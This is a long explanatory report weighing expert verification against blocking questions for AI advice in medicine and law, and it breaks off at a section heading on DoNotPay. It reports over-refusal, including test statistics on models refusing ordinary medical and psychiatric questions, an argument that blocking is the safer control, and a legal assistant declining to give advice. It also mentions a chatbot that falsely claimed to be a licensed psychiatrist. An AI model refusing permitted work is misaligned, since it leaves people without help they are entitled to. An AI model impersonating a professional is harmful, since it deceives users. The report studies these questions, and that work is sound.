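# Expert checks and query restrictions as controls on AI in medicine, law and similar fields

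## Two ways to limit harm from AI advice: expert checks and blocked questions

People now ask AI systems questions they would otherwise take to a doctor, lawyer or therapist, and professionals in those fields use the same systems to draft prescriptions, court filings and replies to patients. Some of the answers are wrong, and the person who receives a wrong drug dose or filing deadline usually cannot tell. Organisations that offer such answers have two main ways to limit the harm. The first is expert verification, in which a person qualified in the field checks the AI's output and can correct or reject it. The second is query restriction, which uses a rule, a filter or the model's training to keep the AI from answering a class of questions.

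Expert checks take up professionals' time and catch only the mistakes those professionals notice. Blocking questions costs almost nothing to run and doesn't depend on anyone spotting errors, but it also removes answers that would have been right. A service can combine the two by blocking a few topics, sending some cases to a clinician and answering the rest without review.

### Forms of expert verification

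Review before release is the strictest form of expert check. The expert approves the output before it reaches the patient, client or court, so a mistake the expert catches does no harm. In retrospective review, the expert checks the output after it has taken effect. Its value depends on whether anyone can still undo the effect. A clinic can phone a patient about a wrong repeat prescription, but once a judge has read a brief that cites an invented case, no one can undo that.

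In sampled review, the organisation checks only some outputs, chosen at random or by risk. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate, which anyone who wants to stop checking needs, but the sample must be large. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint on the time that AI saves, gives a rule for its size. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a given threshold, a reviewer must audit a number of drafts roughly equal to three divided by that threshold, and find no errors in any of them. For a threshold of 0.85%, that means 352 drafts. The rule also assumes that the auditor catches every error, which is optimistic when someone has to read hundreds of drafts.

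With escalation, the AI chooses which cases a human expert reviews. It refers a case if the case meets a set condition, such as the patient mentioning chest pain, or if the AI is unsure. The expert therefore never sees confident mistakes in cases that meet none of the conditions.

Both escalation and risk-based sampling need some signal of which outputs are likely to be wrong, and that signal may not exist. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, another independent preprint, tested four model families on six document tasks from financial services. When the tool stated no confidence in its answers, the reviewer could not prioritise and had to read all of the output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state a confidence for each item, the share the reviewer had to read fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. It would be rash to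 apply the 49% figure to a clinic, because four of the six tasks used clean synthetic documents. When the models summarised real public filings, their stated confidence hardly separated right claims from wrong ones (0.52 on a scale where 0.5 means no separation).

Writers on AI governance often sort the same ground by where the human stands. In the scheme that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance. Supervision over the loop scales well but reveals harm to an individual late, so the recommendation is to layer the three by stakes. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*, a US law firm's advice to health care organisations, applies the idea to hospital tools:

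- Anything patient-facing gets mandatory human review.
- Notes from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the record, get verification steps and random audits.
- Drafts of insurance claims and appeals get performance metrics and an audit log.

These tiers are a lawyer's judgement of what an organisation could defend. They are not a finding about what catches errors.

### Forms of query restriction

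A restriction can cover a topic, such as how to taper a particular drug. It can also cover only individualised advice, meaning a diagnosis, treatment plan or legal recommendation fitted to one person's situation. A chatbot may then explain what a limitation period is but may not tell a user whether hers has run out. This limit is hard to enforce because she can present her own case as hypothetical. A company can also switch off a single product feature, such as the AI summary above the results of certain health searches. A company or a legislature can close a whole service, as Illinois did with AI therapy. Wider restrictions are generally easier to enforce, but they also block more good answers.

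This loss is called over-refusal, which means the AI refuses a question it could have answered safely and usefully. Crude filters cause it by reacting to words. *CLINIC* (2025), an evaluation of language models for healthcare, includes medically ordinary requests that sound alarming, such as questions about killing cancer cells, opioids in palliative care or the definition of a lethal dose of morphine, which a nurse has good reason to ask about. Flat refusals have become rare in published tests. In *HealMed* (2026), none of four commercial models refused more than 0.44% of open medical questions, though that count leaves out answers that withhold the useful part. The few refusals that remain can also affect people who should get an answer. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of 610 mental-health conversations, and the refusals clustered on psychiatric medication and on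 requests written from a clinician's perspective.

### Where the duty to keep an expert comes from

The law limits how organisations can choose between these controls. Licensing laws allow only people with a licence to practise medicine or law, and states have begun to apply these laws to software. Baker Donelson reports that Pennsylvania brought the first state enforcement action against Character.AI, a chatbot company, for the unauthorised practice of medicine, after a chatbot claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. Some statutes also require expert checks. According to Baker Donelson, Texas requires practitioners to review all records that an AI creates.

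Professional conduct rules hold the professional responsible for the work, whoever or whatever drafted it. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a guide by practising lawyers, reports that countries regulate medical AI very differently but agree, from Austrian professional law to Canadian regulatory colleges, that AI may inform clinical judgement but may not replace it. Lawyers likewise answer to the court for what they file. Some AI suppliers' terms of use also allow medical or legal advice only with a qualified professional involved.

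The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between a system's provider and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, a category the Act defines, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system with a button or similar procedure. The Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the requirement that the organisation using the system assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

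Article 14 does not require an expert to approve each answer. It requires human confirmation of results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it. Even there, it allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. The list of covered uses in *Annex III* of the Act also has gaps. It includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services, systems for emergency triage, and tools that help judges research and apply the law, but not a lawyer's own drafting tool. In its published examples, the European Commission counts software that drafts judgments as covered, but not a court website's chatbot, even though the chatbot tells members of the public about deadlines and available remedies.

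The duty also does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026, postponed it. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, including medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Chambers notes that the obligations themselves did not change.

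Article 14 also names the best-known weakness of expert verification, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, based on work on aviation and monitoring tasks. People overlook problems that the system failed to flag, and they act on incorrect advice. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) claims that the bias is most dangerous when the reviewer is short of time and the system seems authoritative. That seems right for a busy clinic, but the evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on pathologists who work with AI, cites studies in which hurried people relied on the machine more and others in which they relied on it less. The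 Act's remedy is to make overseers aware of the bias, but people who are aware of it can still be affected by it.

### Counting errors, hours and lost answers

To compare the two controls one needs a common sum. For verification it is short:

$$\text{errors that get through} = \text{outputs} \times \text{error rate} \times (1 - \text{share reviewed} \times \text{catch rate})$$

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. Lijo applies the same relation to a single draft, where the chance that an error gets through is the chance that the draft contains one multiplied by the chance that the checker misses it. One then weighs the errors against the reviewer's hours and, when questions are blocked, the useful answers withheld.

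An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the standard used to judge errors. In *One note in three* (2026), a count of mistakes by three AI scribes, the share of notes with a flagged error ranged from 28% to 97% depending only on how strict the review standard was. The catch rate depends on two steps, flagging an error and correcting it, and either can fail. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of US food-benefit payments, with an AI that flags likely errors and a human who corrects them, and varies each step separately. At the baseline, the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and the human fixes 80% of the real ones it flags, so together they remove only 64% of detectable errors, and failed corrections still take up the reviewer's time.

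Suppose an AI service produces 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. An expert needs 3 minutes to check an answer and catches 60% of the errors. The service can identify the 300 riskiest questions in advance, and 40 of the 50 errors are in the answers to those questions.

| Control (invented figures) | Expert hours | Errors that get through | Good answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 0 |
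| Check all 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Check 300 at random | 15 | 41 on average | 0 |
| Check the riskiest 300 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Block the riskiest 300 | 0 | 10 | 260 |
| Block the riskiest 300, check the other 700 | 35 | 4 | 260 |

For the targeted check, the "share reviewed" in the formula must be the share of errors the expert sees (40 of 50, or 0.8), not the share of outputs (300 of 1,000). The formula then gives 50 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6), or 26 errors remaining, because the expert catches 24. A random 300 outputs would contain about 15 errors, of which the expert would catch 9. The advantage of targeted review therefore depends almost entirely on the service's ability to identify its mistakes, which Ahuja found to be very weak on real filings. Blocking questions by risk depends on this ability just as much.

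On these figures, blocking leaves half as many errors as checking everything. Checking everything removes a share of errors equal to the expert's catch rate, while blocking removes the share that the blocked questions would have produced. That share is 80% here, so checking does better only if the expert catches more than 80% of errors. Judged on errors alone, blocking is the safer control for any organisation whose experts catch a smaller share of errors than blocking would prevent.

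The other columns point the opposite way. Blocking the riskiest 300 questions prevents 16 more errors than checking them does and saves 15 hours, but it loses 260 good answers, or about 16 for each extra error prevented. Whether that is a fair trade depends on what the questions were about. Checking all 1,000 questions instead of the riskiest 300 takes another 35 hours and catches 6 more errors, or nearly six hours for each. For such cases, Lijo suggests reporting the break-even point and letting readers apply their own stakes. Here, the wider check is justified if an error would take more than about 350 minutes to fix, or do equivalent harm.

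The expert could also spend longer on each check. Lijo borrows a formula from search theory in which the chance of finding an existing error rises quickly at first and then flattens. If an expert finds 60% of errors in 3 minutes, the formula predicts 84% in 6 minutes. In the invented service, the longer checks would take 100 hours and leave 8 errors. The expert would catch 30 errors in the first 50 hours and 12 in the next 50. These figures come from a model, not from measurements of doctors or lawyers.

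Under the same model, the catch rate may not stay constant as the AI improves. People check less when they believe the AI makes few mistakes, and if they underestimate its error rate, they stop sooner and let more errors through. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked figures in business briefs. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, having passed none before. The experiment used one AI model and no people, so it does not establish how human professionals would behave. Still, halving the error rate in the calculation while leaving the catch rate at 60% assumes that checking stays equally effective, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

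This calculation leaves out several things. It counts all errors equally, though a tenfold overdose is more serious than a misspelt drug name that any pharmacist would query, and 26 trivial errors may be better than 10 grave ones. It ignores good answers that a reviewer wrongly "corrects". It also ignores delay. Review before release holds up the 950 right answers along with the 50 wrong ones, and a correct reply on Monday may be useless to a patient who asks on Friday night. Retrospective review avoids the wait, but an error found afterwards should count as caught only if someone can still reverse it.

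The table's largest omission is what people do after the AI refuses to answer. Its figures leave out anything that happens after a question is blocked. If people then see a doctor, they get a good answer, and blocking works better than the figures show. If they ask another chatbot that is wrong just as often, the 40 errors still happen but aren't counted against the first service. Some people will do nothing, which may be the worst of the three outcomes when the question is about chest pain.

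## Lawyers who must check AI-written court filings

Courts required lawyers to check their filings long before anyone drafted one with AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court promises that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments, including every citation, have support. A named expert therefore reviews the document before it is filed and can be punished if that review fails. Failures are unusually visible because the other side and the judge can look up the same citations, and courts publish what they find.

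### The signing lawyer's duty

The best-known early case is Mata v. Avianca, an airline passenger's injury claim in New York. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and it produced court decisions that did not exist, known as hallucinations. A colleague signed the brief without reading the cases, and the lawyers kept defending them after the airline questioned them. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers for failing to verify the cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts that the judge relied on Rule 11 and the court's inherent power. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes the judge's finding of bad faith, which was based on "acts of conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court.

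In July 2024 the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied the existing duties of competence, confidentiality, communication and candour to generative AI. The association's ethics opinions guide lawyers but do not bind them. Under the opinion, managers must set clear policies on AI use, and the amount of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". That wording leaves room for lighter checks on a dependable tool, but judges have been stricter about output that goes into a filing. In Farris, an April 2026 case that Vaquill describes, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an assistant that Westlaw sells to lawyers. A federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted suppliers.

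English judges took the same line in Ayinde, a claim against a London council in which the claimant's lawyers cited five authorities that did not exist. Regan (2025) noted in *The insider* that there was no accepted explanation of where they came from. Ritchie (2025) dealt with the claim itself in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*. Two senior judges then considered whether to start contempt proceedings, according to Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025). Their June 2025 ruling, the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), also covered Al-Haroun, in which a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research and 18 of the 45 cited cases were invented. The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even when someone else did the research, just as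 they answer for a trainee's work.

In both Mata and Al-Haroun, the lawyer who answered for the document had not done the research. Courts let lawyers share work but not hand off the duty to check it. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) follows a New York case in which a lawyer had let other people use his court login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One brief still contained a chatbot's line introducing a "more coherent version of the text", and the judge treated that line as evidence that he had abandoned his duty. Penalties vary with conduct. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach of the conduct rules over one brief but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

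### Counting the failed checks

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis, keeps a public database of decisions in which a party relied on material hallucinated by AI. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill published the most recent breakdown by type of filer, using data downloaded on 12 October, when the database held 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 US entries, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) lawyers. The lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October.

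Only the cases involving lawyers are failures of expert checking. Someone without a lawyer has no expert to check the filing, whether she drafts it with a general chatbot or a legal service sold directly to the public. The first qualified person to read her citations is usually the opposing lawyer or the judge.

Even for lawyers, the count is a poor guide to how often checks fail. Charlotin lists a case only if the court discusses AI use in more than a passing reference, and normally only if it finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated content. He doesn't track fake citations that nobody noticed. US cases dominate partly because US court records are easier to search, and many entries record a warning but no sanction. Most importantly, there is no public record of the invented cases that lawyers remove before filing, so no one can use the database to work out what share they catch.

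*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million filed since the start of 2023 and gets a rate of one in 41,000. The risk for a filing that an AI did help write must be higher, by an unknown factor, because many of those 40 million cases probably involved no AI-written brief, and some involved no brief at all.

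New entries have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. That is plausible, but the counts for recent quarters may still rise as courts and contributors add older decisions. The errors may also be getting harder to spot. In February the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

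Britain has fewer recorded cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a list kept by a barrister, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Most errors come from people without lawyers, often in employment tribunals, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). That report, however, was about a senior crown prosecutor who had cited an invented case. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search. If so, a ban on chatbots in her office would not have prevented the error.

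### Firms that had a written checking rule

In December 2025 an Illinois court fined a firm of about 440 lawyers $50,000, and one of its partners $10,000, over false citations and quotations in the firm's post-trial filings. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that the firm had once required its IT department and its leadership to approve any use of AI in a brief. By the time of this case, the firm had replaced that restriction with a rule that any lawyer who used AI had to review the output "meticulously".

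The drafter, a partner with eleven years' experience, generated text with ChatGPT and did not check it. She told the court that she knew AI could hallucinate but had not understood that it could make up case law. She also knew that other partners would review the brief. They did, but none of them caught the invented case. Lead counsel did not consider looking up cases part of his final review.

Opposing counsel found the citation, and lead counsel argued that it was one out of 58. Opposing counsel then identified fourteen places where the cited cases did not support the brief's claims, including made-up quotations and holdings (the points of law a court decided). They also found hallucinations in two earlier filings. The written rule had made the drafter responsible for the whole check, and apparently no one was assigned to confirm that she had done it.

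Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most profitable law firms in the world, had a stricter-sounding rule. City AM's *Elite law firm apologises for AI ‘hallucinations’ in bankruptcy case* reports that the firm told its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". In April 2026 it still filed a motion that misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist. The opponents again found the errors. Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026) reports that the head of the restructuring practice apologised to the judge and admitted that the firm's AI policies had not been followed. The firm did not disclose who was responsible. A lack of money for checking is unlikely to explain the errors, since City AM puts the firm's typical rate at $3,000 an hour.

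A filing can also contain errors even after a reviewer catches them in a draft. In a Louisiana injury case, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that did not appear in the original decisions or misrepresented them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the penalty, imposed in May, was a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course.

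In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a New York trademark case, the defence lawyer relied on three rounds of AI review for his brief and never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cited cases did not exist. He filed more false citations after the judge challenged him, and in February 2026 she entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a ruling on the merits. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) adds that in October the court ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

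Judges differ on how much to blame the firm. The Delaware Court of Chancery fined a lawyer at Richards Layton & Finger $2,500 for failing to verify a brief but chose not to penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. An Alabama federal judge, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026), was less forgiving of a firm that paid for an AI tool and encouraged its lawyers to use it but could not explain how it had enforced any policy on responsible use. Whether a firm enforced its policy is a more useful test than whether it had one, since written rules in Illinois and at Sullivan & Cromwell did not prevent errors.

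### Error rates of legal research tools

Companies that supply law firms have responded by offering better tools. These use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a collection of real legal documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. Some sellers claimed that this eliminated hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) ran the first preregistered test of such products, meaning that they published their method before collecting results. They put about 200 legal questions to the tools and counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support the claim, so an answer could fail even if every case in it was real. The products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database.

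Those figures describe products from 2024 and may not match current error rates. A more recent test, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), examined general models on Indian law, so it provides little evidence about products with a legal database. The models answered with high confidence on established contract principles and older case law. On recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to India's Specific Relief Act, the rate of high-confidence errors reached 31.7%. A lawyer who checked only the answers the model marked as doubtful would miss these errors.

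Mondaq's *6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* describes a 2026 ruling against two lawyers, who owe more than $116,000 between them. The judges noted that hallucinations are more likely when little or no real authority supports a point. An AI asked for a case supporting such a point tends to make one up. A reviewer can therefore start with the citations behind the weakest and most convenient arguments.

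The evidence that specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots is thin. The Straits Times reports that Charlotin's data suggest they are, but Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. One cannot calculate error rates from these numbers without knowing how many briefs each tool helped to write.

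Some offices have concluded that they should limit what AI writes. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that New Jersey's public defender office explored using generative models for daily work and encountered hallucinations, incomplete answers and trouble with legal nuance. The paper calls such failure rates unacceptable when a client's criminal case is at stake and favours retrieval, in which software finds existing documents for a lawyer to read. Lawyers using retrieval don't get a drafted answer, but they also have no AI-written statements of law to verify.

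### Whether checking cancels the time saved

The best evidence that AI saves lawyers time comes from a controlled trial by Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), *AI-Powered Lawyering*. They randomly assigned law students to do six legal tasks with Vincent AI (a retrieval-based legal tool), with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with no AI. Productivity rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by about 38% to 115% with Vincent and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. Students using Vincent produced about as many hallucinations as those with no AI, while those using o1-preview produced somewhat more. However, the trial tested drafting by students, who didn't have to sign the work and answer to a judge for it.

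Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the signature changes the result. Because AI output can be false in ways the user cannot see, and because a lawyer must not mislead a court, any gain in speed brings a matching need for manual checking. He concludes that the net value to lawyers will often be negligible. His argument is about what professional duties require, and he did not time anyone at work. It is easy to put into a formula:

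$$\text{net time saved} = T_{\text{by hand}} - T_{\text{with AI}} - n \times t$$

Here *n* is the number of citations and *t* is the time needed to check each one. Suppose AI cuts the work on a brief with 58 citations, as in the Illinois case, from 20 hours to 8. If the lawyer only confirms that each case exists, at one minute per case, she spends about an hour and still saves 11. If she reads enough of each decision to see whether it supports her sentence, at 12 minutes per case, she spends 11.6 hours and saves 24 minutes. These times are invented, but they show that the paradox depends on what "checking" means.

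It also depends on what the 20 hours consisted of. A lawyer who researches by hand reads the cases to find them, so checking is already part of the work. If AI saves time mainly by letting the lawyer skip that reading, the lawyer must still do it to verify the filing, and Yuvaraj is right. If AI saves time on structure, wording or documents the lawyer already knows well, most of that saving should remain. The trial is partly consistent with this, since its largest gains came in tasks such as drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. So the paradox seems strong for legal research and much weaker for other drafting.

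At $300 an hour, those 11.6 hours of reading would cost $3,480. By Vaquill's count, the median payment is $3,000 in US lawyer cases that record one, and a lawyer who skips the check may never be caught. Fines alone therefore give lawyers only a weak reason to read every case. Courts have also imposed heavier sanctions than fines, such as the default judgment in Flycatcher and the six-month suspension from practice before the Ninth Circuit that two lawyers received in Lnu v. Blanche in June 2026.

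### What automated citation checks miss

If software could do the checking, *t* would fall and the paradox would weaken. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, PelAIkan, from his work on the database. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, consider using such software to relieve judges. How much it can help depends on the kind of error, since each kind needs a different check. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports LawDistrict's breakdown of 3,609 documented errors by kind.

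| Error | Share of documented errors | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 53% | Look up the citation in a case database |
| False quotation | 20% | Search the real decision for the quoted words |
| Real case misdescribed | 26% | Read the decision and compare it with the claim |

A program that did the two mechanical checks perfectly would find about 73% of these errors. It would probably find a smaller share of all errors, because invented cases are the easiest to catch, according to Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, and are therefore likely to be over-represented in court records. Judges also leave misdescribed cases out of their counts. In a New York ruling excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), the judge excluded real cases on the right topic whose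 holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterised, although he called such citations grossly misleading.

A brief can misdescribe a case and still pass the mechanical checks, because the citation itself is accurate. Suppose a brief cites a real decision for the rule that a tenant may withhold rent, and quotes a sentence to that effect. The sentence is in the decision, but the judge was summarising the tenant's argument before rejecting it, which a checker would notice only by reading the surrounding pages.

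A language model can do that reading too, but its own errors then need checking, as the three rounds of AI review in Flycatcher show. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes that a language model write the draft and a separate verifier, following fixed logical rules, reject whatever it cannot prove, much as proof-checking software does in mathematics. This could work for rules that translate cleanly into logic, such as a filing deadline. It seems less likely to settle what a judgment stands for, since competent lawyers often disagree about that.

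A citation checker cannot check statements that have no citation. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, the court found that removing fake cases but keeping the statements of law they had supported did not correct the filing, and called it a cover-up. A citation checker would have passed the amended passages because they had no citations to look up. In the Illinois case, a lookup would have found the one invented case before the firm filed its brief, but opposing counsel had to compare the brief with the courts' decisions to find the other fourteen errors.

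## Garfield AI and DoNotPay: legal help sold to the public

Two companies have sold AI legal help directly to people who have no lawyer, with different safeguards. Garfield AI recovers small debts in England and Wales as a regulated law firm, and a solicitor is accountable for what its software writes. DoNotPay sold Americans a "robot lawyer" that no lawyer had tested, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law.

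### The conditions on Garfield's approval

Philip Young, a former commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, built Garfield for people owed up to £10,000, the limit for England's simplified small claims procedure. Young described the process on the podcast The Geek in Review (2025). A user uploads an unpaid invoice and any written contract. The software extracts the details and screens out claims with an obvious obstacle, such as an expired time limit or a clause that sends disputes to arbitration. It then drafts a letter demanding payment and, if the debtor doesn't pay, the court claim. After that, it can apply for judgment if the debtor ignores the claim, or prepare the trial papers if the debtor contests it.

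English law allows only authorised firms to conduct litigation, so Garfield needed the approval of the Solicitors Regulation Authority, or SRA, which announced its decision in May 2025 after an eight-month process. The regulator's statement describes these safeguards:

- Garfield takes a step only when the client has approved it.
- The system cannot propose case law, because language models are prone to invent it.
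- The firm has processes for checking the quality of its work, and oversight of claims is greater in the initial launch phase.
- Named solicitors are responsible for all of the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance.

A client who is asked to approve a letter can correct its facts. A plumber, for example, knows whether he finished the work in March and whether the customer still owes him £900. But he probably can't tell whether the letter follows the court's rules for such demands, which leaves the legal check to the firm.

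The SRA did not say how many documents a solicitor must read, or for how long. Young told The Geek in Review that he was checking everything at first, and that he and the regulator expected the firm to move eventually to checking a sample. He would then concentrate on the riskiest work, which he considers to be defended claims. He also meets the SRA quarterly, according to an interview in the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*.

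The Law Gazette reported that the firm had five employees and remarked that Young could not keep checking every output if the system became popular. Artificial Lawyer's *Is Garfield the ‘1st AI-Driven Law Firm’ A Big Deal?* (2025) found only one solicitor at the firm, Young. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists him as head of both legal practice and finance. This makes it clear who is accountable, but it also means that the man checking the product designed it and runs the business that sells it.

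Sampling requires a track record, and Garfield will build one much faster for simple claims than for defended ones. The firm says that users have started more than 600 claims. Under the sample-size rule in Lijo's preprint, an auditor who found no errors in 600 letters could claim an error rate below 0.5%. But Young estimates that debtors defend only 2% to 5% of small claims, which would be 12 to 30 of the 600. Even 30 defended cases without an error would only support claiming a rate below 10%. Young's plan to keep reading the defended cases therefore makes sense statistically as well as legally. It is unclear whether the move to sampling has begun.

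### Why a ban on case law costs little in a debt claim

Young told the American Arbitration Association that small debt cases depend heavily on facts and are rarely legally complicated. The first letter must state how much the debtor owes, what for, since when and with what interest. None of that requires case law, and without case law Garfield cannot invent, misquote or misdescribe a case. Those three errors account for nearly all the documented mistakes that LawDistrict counted in AI-assisted court filings.

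The ban should also be easy to enforce. Case citations follow standard formats, so ordinary software can find and block them, but it can't do the same with individualised advice.

The software could still misread a due date, name the wrong company as the debtor or misstate a legal rule without citing anything. The client may notice the first two errors, but only a lawyer is likely to notice the third.

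In other legal work, the same ban would remove much of what the client is paying for. In a negligence claim, lawyers argue about whether someone took reasonable care by comparing the facts with earlier decisions. An appeal often depends on whether the judge applied those decisions correctly. A tool that could not mention earlier decisions might still organise the evidence, but it could hardly write the argument. The ban may come to limit Garfield more too. In 2025 Young planned to add debts between landlords and tenants and debts from loans, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*, and both can raise harder legal questions than an unpaid invoice.

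Garfield has a second restriction that probably disadvantages its users more. Legal Era reports that, according to the firm's website, Garfield does not advise on the merits of a case. In 2026 the Law Gazette tried the service with a joke interview question. The assistant replied that it could not act as a lawyer or give legal advice and suggested instructing a solicitor, an odd answer given that Garfield is itself a law firm.

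It also withholds a frank account of the case's weaknesses, which a claimant needs and which HCR Law's *Can I Use AI To Help With My Dispute?* (2026) describes as part of a lawyer's job. Someone with a weak £7,000 claim could pay a £455 court fee and provoke a counterclaim without anyone warning her that she is likely to lose. The small claims rules limit her losses, since the loser generally doesn't pay the winner's legal costs.

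### Garfield's prices and first trial

At launch, Garfield charged £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter before court action. *Transparency costs for CDL* (2026), a conventional law firm's price list, puts a letter of claim at £90 including tax, twelve times the price of Garfield's formal letter. For a court claim between £5,001 and £10,000, the firm charges £390 on top of the £455 court fee.

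The first Garfield claim to win at trial fell in that range. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, said a hospitality business owed her £7,000. The business hired solicitors and counterclaimed. Garfield drafted her claim, her response to the counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial bundle, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. When she decided not to represent herself, Garfield instructed Dominic Li, a junior barrister, to argue the case. After a three-hour trial on 14 May 2026, the court awarded her the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim. She paid around £400 in Garfield fees, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*.

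Li said that the dispute depended on an oral agreement and that advocacy at the trial remained essential. So the restricted system prepared the facts, and a human expert handled the legal argument. Li called the drafts "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial", according to Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026). Young took the judge's silence about Garfield as a compliment, but that silence is weak evidence of quality. The result is better evidence, because the other side's solicitor and barrister had every reason to look for mistakes and still lost.

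Legal Cheek also says that no lawyer handled the work before the trial. If so, either Young had stopped checking every document, or Legal Cheek didn't count his checks as handling the work. If he was still checking the AI's drafts, the case doesn't show that they need no review.

By June 2026 the firm said it had "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000 in just over a year. That is roughly £830 for each of the 600 claims. These are the firm's own figures, and "resolved" could include settlements for much less than the debt. The success rate is unknown because the firm did not say how many claims failed or are still open, or how many users gave up.

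### What DoNotPay had not tested

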